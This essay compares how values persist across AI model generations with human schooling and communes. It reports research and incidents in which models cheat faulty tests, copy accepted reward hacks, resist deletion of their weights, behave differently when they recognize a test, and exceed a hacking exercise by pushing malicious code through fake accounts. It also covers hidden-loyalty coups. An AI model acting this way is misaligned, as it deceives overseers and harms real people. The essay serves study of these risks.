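A judge model can pass on a trait without writing any training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a judge with a favorite animal then scored. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved detectably toward the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. The effects were small. In a typical case, the odds of one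 animal's name over the other's differed by about 7 percent between the two students. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

In IBM's article *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said developers need to worry about the effect in only "a limited number of settings", because the two models must share the same base. A company mostly avoids the effect if it pretrains a new base for its next model, but not if it keeps improving the same one. However, the same-base condition may apply mainly to data such as number sequences, since another team has passed traits between different kinds of model through ordinary language, which makes up most synthetic data.

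A developer that knows which trait to look for can test for it directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for an unknown trait. The researchers have one teacher write several unrelated datasets, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the weights change. The skills learned vary between datasets, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. Exaggerating that common change makes the trait obvious. The method recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for, but it may miss a trait that the teacher needs to do the tasks.

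### When a narrow fault becomes a broad one

A flaw in training data can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples (Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*) in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. Afterward it wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including one that AI should enslave humanity. It gave such answers to about 20 percent of a set of these questions, compared with none for the original model, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026).

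Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on the same kind of insecure code didn't become misaligned in this way when the user in the training conversations wanted the code for teaching (*Follow the Gradient* (2026)). The context apparently changed what the model learned from the code. Insecure code is harmless when a teacher asks for it as a bad example, but giving it to an unsuspecting customer is a kind of deception.

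Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how general the finding is. They point out that the 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, and that the rate was 6 percent on the 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The leading developers' models are also large, so this result gives them little reassurance.

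They also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Where full training caused misalignment, stopping earlier avoided it and kept an average of 93 percent of what the model had learned about the task. But a developer has to know that something is wrong to decide when to stop. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

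More training can hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers gave misaligned models further training on helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The misaligned answers nearly disappeared from standard tests, but occasionally returned when a question resembled the original insecure-code data. The preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' work similarly depended on the prompt. A model that passes a test may therefore still have a trait that appears only under other conditions.

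### Tests over several generations

Two 2026 studies followed traits through long chains of models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. They trained each new model on text the previous one had written, and another model rated how strongly each generation showed the trait.

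When every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. In one experiment, a mystical, gushing tone lasted for 20 generations without getting stronger. When the models wrote documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth also depended on tiny details. Belief in luck increased when the first model learned from 24 examples but almost vanished with 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one eventually replied almost entirely in lucky emojis.

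However, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The models also lost less coherence. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this growth. A developer that repeatedly updates the same model on the answers its users like best is closer to the riskier setup, in which each generation continues from the last.

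Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, did the same for subliminal learning. They trained a small model to prefer owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those numbers. They repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned an owl when they asked the models to choose an animal.

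| Model | Answers mentioning an owl |
|---|---|
| Original base | 0 |
| First teacher | 100 |
| Generation 1 | 56 |
| Generation 10 | 21 |

Most of the loss came in the first step, and the decay then slowed. Each model kept about 86 percent of its predecessor's rate between generations one and five, and about 93 percent between generations five and ten. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference for owls would eventually disappear, as iterated learning from a base without that preference would suggest, or settle at a low level.

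Vo and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity. When they removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activity still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. Adding that difference to an untrained base model's activity made it mention owls in 19 percent of its answers, again without a system prompt. A developer who tested only the models' written answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

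These chains show what can happen but not how often it does. The researchers chose two of the three first teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. In another chain, where the teacher wrote mostly words and almost nothing passed, the trait died out. A liking for owls is also a much simpler trait than honesty.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examines values more like those in a constitution. In its 54 experiments, six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared from the first rewrite in most runs of every model, and in some cases lasted through more than 100 changes. No model adopted harmful goals, even when it was free to choose its own. But the study recorded the values the models wrote down, and the models might not act on them. GPT-4o's later revisions were also so slight that a judge couldn't tell them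 from the versions they replaced, so they barely tested whether its values would last.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive public releases. It found that the values the models expressed became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5, with the same pattern in the Qwen and Llama families. Developers changed the data, the methods and sometimes the targets between releases, so the comparison can't show how much any model inherited from the one before.

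A model might also try to preserve itself in its successor. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on short statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole family of models. The statements contained no wishes or value judgments, but models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. When given control over a successor, such models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

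OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from pursuing self-preservation as an end in itself. Hao and Ho point out that the spec doesn't define the self. A model that saw its goal as its self could accept deletion and still try to pass that goal on.

No published test seems to have tracked the values in a constitution through several generations of leading models, each helping to train the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats whether goals survive long sequences of updates as an open question. It adds that if a system changes its own method of improvement, people must recheck any guarantee they established for the old method.

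### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also influence one another while they work, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to bypass or special-case the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

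Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating could start without a planted cheater. A third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, mainly because their instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

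Agents often copied cheats even after they had been caught. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks that agents treat acceptance as permission. They can also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected.

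Warnings worked better when they came early. When an honest agent told the team that the test was faulty and restated the rule, 20 percent cheated if nobody had labeled the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the system had already accepted it.

The habit was less durable than these figures suggest. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for the others. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

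Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread among agents doing mathematical research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how it spread through a shared library.

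The weights of Vaid's agents did not change, so a later model would not automatically inherit their cheating. It could do so if a developer trained it on the agents' accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether that would cause lasting misalignment, though Betley and colleagues' results are a reason to check.

### Changes made by operators

A company can also change a model's behavior overnight by editing its instructions. This happened twice in 2025 to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X.

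In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its normal review and made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the company said it violated xAI's internal policies and core values. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

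By xAI's account, this was capture, because someone with access to Grok used it to promote their own view. The company did not say who.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update to the code that ran Grok on X, not the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and added instructions to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its values to be engaging, and to echo users' extremist posts.

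xAI did not call the July change unauthorized, so it looks more like a badly written instruction than capture. The company had an interest in blaming a few lines of text, which it could delete in minutes, and not a model that had taken months to train. But a well-trained model should be able to match someone's tone without praising Hitler, so the training may have been partly at fault as well.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the July posts. Within a week, it said that it had corrected two faults. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes about its predecessor and answered "Hitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said about the subject, in order to agree with the company.

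## Which lessons from human programs apply to AI models

Without a direct test of whether a constitution's values last through several generations of AI models, developers have to reason partly from other cases. The argument for learning from schools and communes goes like this:

- Successors learn their values from imperfect teachers.
- The designers can see how successors behave, but not what they value.
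- The designers choose the values to aim for, and can change them.
- In human programs like this, values often drifted, and the people in charge sometimes reinterpreted the program or used it for their own ends.
- AI training works in the same way, so developers should expect similar trouble.

### How close is the comparison?

A developer can train every new model on the same written constitution and start from a fresh base each time, whereas a child at Twin Oaks could learn only from the adults who happened to live there that year. The proof that chains of learners drift back to their prior beliefs assumes that each one learns only from the one before, so it fits a commune that has lost its founders better than a developer who keeps returning to the original text. AI models still have imperfect teachers, though, because an older model's preferences can reach a newer one even through lists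 of numbers.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between behavior and values. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

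*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Similarly, in the 1920s tests, most of the American schoolchildren who condemned cheating had cheated.

AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which avoids the question of what the model values. But designers still have to infer from the model's behavior in tests how it will act everywhere else.

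AI developers control which values they aim for at least as fully as any government did. A company can rewrite its model's constitution at any time and decide what else goes into the training data, while Japan's education ministry could not decide what pupils heard at home. But this control doesn't guarantee the result, because a model can pick up a trait even from strictly filtered training data.

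Even if all this is true of AI training, models may not drift for the reasons people did. Many of those reasons came from the learners. Mothers on the kibbutz wanted their children near them at night, and the sons of German immigrants may have resented a ban on their parents' language. A model has no family ties that could compete with its training. Other causes came from the people in charge, such as the Japanese minister who commissioned a warlike commentary, or the East German officials who whitewashed reports. AI companies also employ people with careers and deadlines, so lessons about those in charge should carry over better than lessons about learners.

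Dog breeding might be a closer comparison to AI development than schooling is. A comment under Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who points out that people decide which AI models to develop and release, just as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce, and companies try to eliminate behavior that customers dislike. This is reassuring up to a point, but an AI model, unlike a dog, may be able to tell when it is being tested and change its behavior.

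### Copies, reruns and short generations

AI developers can run experiments that were impossible at Twin Oaks or in Leipzig. Järviniemi and colleagues could put the same model back into the same situation repeatedly, but nobody could rerun the Twin Oaks children's house with the same children and a steadier staff. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, while East German officials had no comparable way to check what an apprentice believed. Vo and colleagues (2026) found traces of a preference for owls inside a model that had stopped mentioning them.

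In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes storing exact copies of an AI system's weights in several places, so that the original can be reloaded later to check its successors. Human programs don't have this option, and Kat Kinkade couldn't bring back the members of 1967 to ask what they had meant by equality.

But copying spreads faults too. A bad teacher harms one class, while a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks and the copies handle 50 million tasks a day, it will appear about 500 times a day. Changing supplier may not help, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

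Model generations are also very short. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, all of which Anthropic released within four months in 2025. Researchers who studied school programs needed follow-ups of a year or two to see how much of the effect faded. A developer who waited that long would be testing a model that had already helped to train several others. Short generations help research because a single experiment can cover many of them, as when Roe and colleagues followed a trait through 20. But this helps only if someone runs the experiment before the next release.

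### Tests that a model can recognize

Hartshorne and May found that a child's honesty on one test barely predicted the same child's honesty on another, which suggests that models should be judged by their conduct in many different situations. AISI's tests of Claude models are a step in this direction, since they examine how a model tends to behave as well as what it is capable of, though the institute calls such tests "still nascent".

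The best objection is that variety doesn't help much if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes a share *q* of tests. It misbehaves in a share *a* of the tests it recognizes, and in a share *m* of all other tasks. The tester will measure a misconduct rate of

qa + (1 − q)m

Suppose a model recognizes 30 percent of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10 percent of all other tasks. Testers will measure a misconduct rate of 7 percent. If they measure 2.1 percent for the next model, training may have reduced misconduct outside recognized tests from 10 to 3 percent. But that rate may also still be 10 percent, with the model now recognizing 79 percent of tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

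Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI have a disagreement of this kind about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they differ over whether to credit better training or awareness of being tested. Such awareness doesn't always appear in a model's output, so a tester who reads only the output can miss it. Failure First's table of figures from Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, puts unspoken awareness of being tested at about 29 percent.

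Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. A model that attacks only people it believes are simulated is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

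Varied testing is still worth doing, because a fault can go unnoticed in a situation that nobody tried, but it needs support from records of ordinary work. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before its staff used the model's agents more widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behavior appeared only afterward, when the company monitored the model in internal use.

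### People with bad news

In East Germany, officials made reports on young people's beliefs look more favorable as they passed them upward, and the leaders ignored the warnings that did reach them. AI organizations have recently been more open. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed what went wrong in the institute's own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests.

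Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models did, and found three of these cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, its staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as serious. No human program has had such a complete record of conduct, but Anthropic discovered the gap in its scan only when it was preparing transcripts for an outsider.

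Junior employees may not be able to report failures safely, even at a company that publishes them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It may not cover an employee whose only concern is that a model has become less honest.

The best objection to openness is that a detailed public account of a test could end up in the next model's training data and help that model recognize the test. This problem is specific to AI; Leipzig's apprentices never read the institute's files. Confidential reports to an outside body avoid most of the problem.

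The lesson about bad news carries over almost unchanged, because employees with bosses still have to report most of it. The difference is that models now report results too, and a developer who rewards an agent only for finished work may teach it to leave out the faults it noticed.

### Who explains the constitution

Japan's education ministry could change what pupils learned from the Imperial Rescript on Education without changing its text. AI companies have the same power over their models, because they control both the constitution and how models are trained to interpret it. The closest thing to separate control of the two is that Anthropic and OpenAI publish their texts, so outside testers such as AISI can compare a model's behavior with them.

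A company may need to correct a bad interpretation quickly, and a committee might have been slower to remove the instructions behind Grok's praise of Hitler. The company could therefore make emergency changes alone and submit them for review afterward.

Finding an independent interpreter is harder. A philosophy professor wrote the official commentary on the Rescript, but a minister had chosen him. A company that can appoint and dismiss the people who check its interpretation has given up little control.

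The danger grows if AI systems come to do the work of officials and soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes power needs many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty to the systems it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

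A coup aided by AI models with hidden loyalties would be capture on a larger scale than anything attempted by the officials of the Soviet youth league, who mostly wanted money. The unauthorized change to Grok was easy to notice, but a hidden loyalty could have no visible effect until it was needed. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers put rules against helping with coups into their models' written values, check models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the strongest systems.

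The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on AI replacing most of the people whose cooperation a coup needs, which hasn't happened. Competing companies could also expose one another. But such checks would be hard to impose on people who already controlled a loyal AI workforce, so the case for having different people control the text and its interpretation is stronger for AI than it was for Japan.

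### Habits from before training

Twin Oaks ended up largely with the values its recruits brought, which suggests that a model's earlier dispositions might also return. Developers can check for this by testing a model with many varied prompts after its final training. The tests in *Conditional misalignment* exposed hidden faults this way.

The best objection is that a developer can change a model's earlier dispositions, while a commune had to accept the society its recruits grew up in. If a base model has learned unwanted dispositions from web text, the developer can train a new one on different text. Earlier dispositions also don't always return. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, some traits grew stronger with each generation instead of fading.

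In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives a mind wants that nobody could have predicted. Evolution favored a taste for sweet food, and people later satisfied it by inventing sucralose, a sweetener with almost no nutritional value. A powerful AI might similarly want things that resemble what its makers trained for but lack what made the originals good.

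Commenters on Hanson's essay disagree about how unpredictable this is. Falk Lieder thinks the taste for sucralose was foreseeable, because evolution gave people a rough detector for a useful food, and rough detectors are easy to fool. Erich Grunewald replies that nobody could have predicted chess or monasticism in this way.

If Lieder is right, developers can anticipate some failures by asking which shortcuts their training rewards. For example, a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to please the judge instead of telling the truth. So developers have good reason to test for old dispositions, but not to assume that every failure will be one of them.

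### Values that never change

Most people who grew up under Nazi schooling were not committed antisemites when researchers surveyed them decades later. In that case, it was very good that most students did not keep their teachers' values.

C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), feared what would happen if programs to engineer the next generation's values succeeded. He thought earlier educators' plans had achieved little, and he credited the "beneficent obstinacy" of real mothers, nurses and children. Each generation has some power over the next, but the next can resist. A generation that perfected the technique could decide what all later ones wanted, so what people called humanity's power over itself would be the power of a few people over everyone born afterward.

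Lewis also argued that teachers had traditionally passed on a morality they felt bound by themselves, like "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The "Conditioners", by contrast, could manufacture any conscience they liked, so he worried that they would have no standard left for choosing one and would follow their impulses. This part of his argument is weaker, because many people doubt that morality is objective and still care about strangers. A developer who trains a model to be honest because people have long valued honesty also resembles the old birds more than the Conditioners, but still decides which parts of that tradition the model will learn.

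MacAskill thinks the technique is now in sight. He notes that past rulers died, and could neither fix the next generation's values precisely nor set up institutions that would reliably serve their goals. Designed beings would remove these limits. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in once its long-term future, previously quite uncertain, has narrowed to a much smaller set of likely outcomes.

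In MacAskill's summary of their argument, a dominant government first trains a highly capable AI to understand and enforce a constitution. It gives this AI control of the police and the army, or makes their robots obey the constitution. It also stores copies of the AI's weights. As the AI systems in use learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they are still faithful to the constitution, as if the US Supreme Court could consult James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Exact copies would protect a bad constitution from drift just as well as a good one.

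The rulers could secure lasting power in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, they would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten steps, which would add up to 10,230 years of rule. If they had to renew their power every 10 years at the same odds, ruling that long would take 1,023 successes in a row, which is practically impossible. The scenario depends heavily on each period of control being longer than the last. For control to last indefinitely, the risk of failure at each step would also have to keep shrinking.

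The economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of this argument in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He notes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and that software can last forever but changes and "consistently rots". These examples don't quite answer the point about stored copies, because a saved file stays the same while the world around it changes. But a model reloaded from that file would know nothing about those changes. It would have to learn about them, and might drift as it did, or else judge situations it didn't understand. Holden Karnofsky, who has also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of the idea is "pretty hand-wavy".

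Hanson doubts that change in AI values is a disaster. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls AIs our descendants and says they should be free to choose what they become. People are giving them human traits such as love, laughter and respect for law, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they build. He also argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would apply to any descendants who changed, including human ones. But models pass on faults as readily as virtues, and no experiment so far suggests that love or laughter would spread more reliably than a fondness for owls. Hanson also does not think all change is harmless. In a later Overcoming Bias post, he wants "deliberate steering" to replace accidental cultural change, with more weight on values that help groups adapt.

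MacAskill doesn't want to lock in today's values. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people now would regard their victory as moral progress, and that no generation should assume it has reached the end of moral progress. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which he prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in is unavoidable, but thinks it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether. He concedes that removing it may require locking in some institutions. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect open debate would also be strong enough to end it.

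MacAskill's Forethought series on improving the long-term future proposes "explicitly temporary commitments". An AI developer could, for example, make its constitution lapse after two years unless someone renews it. The Imperial Rescript was declared infallible for all ages, while the members of Los Horcones could change their behavior code whenever everyone agreed, and they kept their values for at least 26 years. But whoever controlled the renewal could use it to take control of the constitution, so the rules about who may revise it would need to be harder to change than the values.
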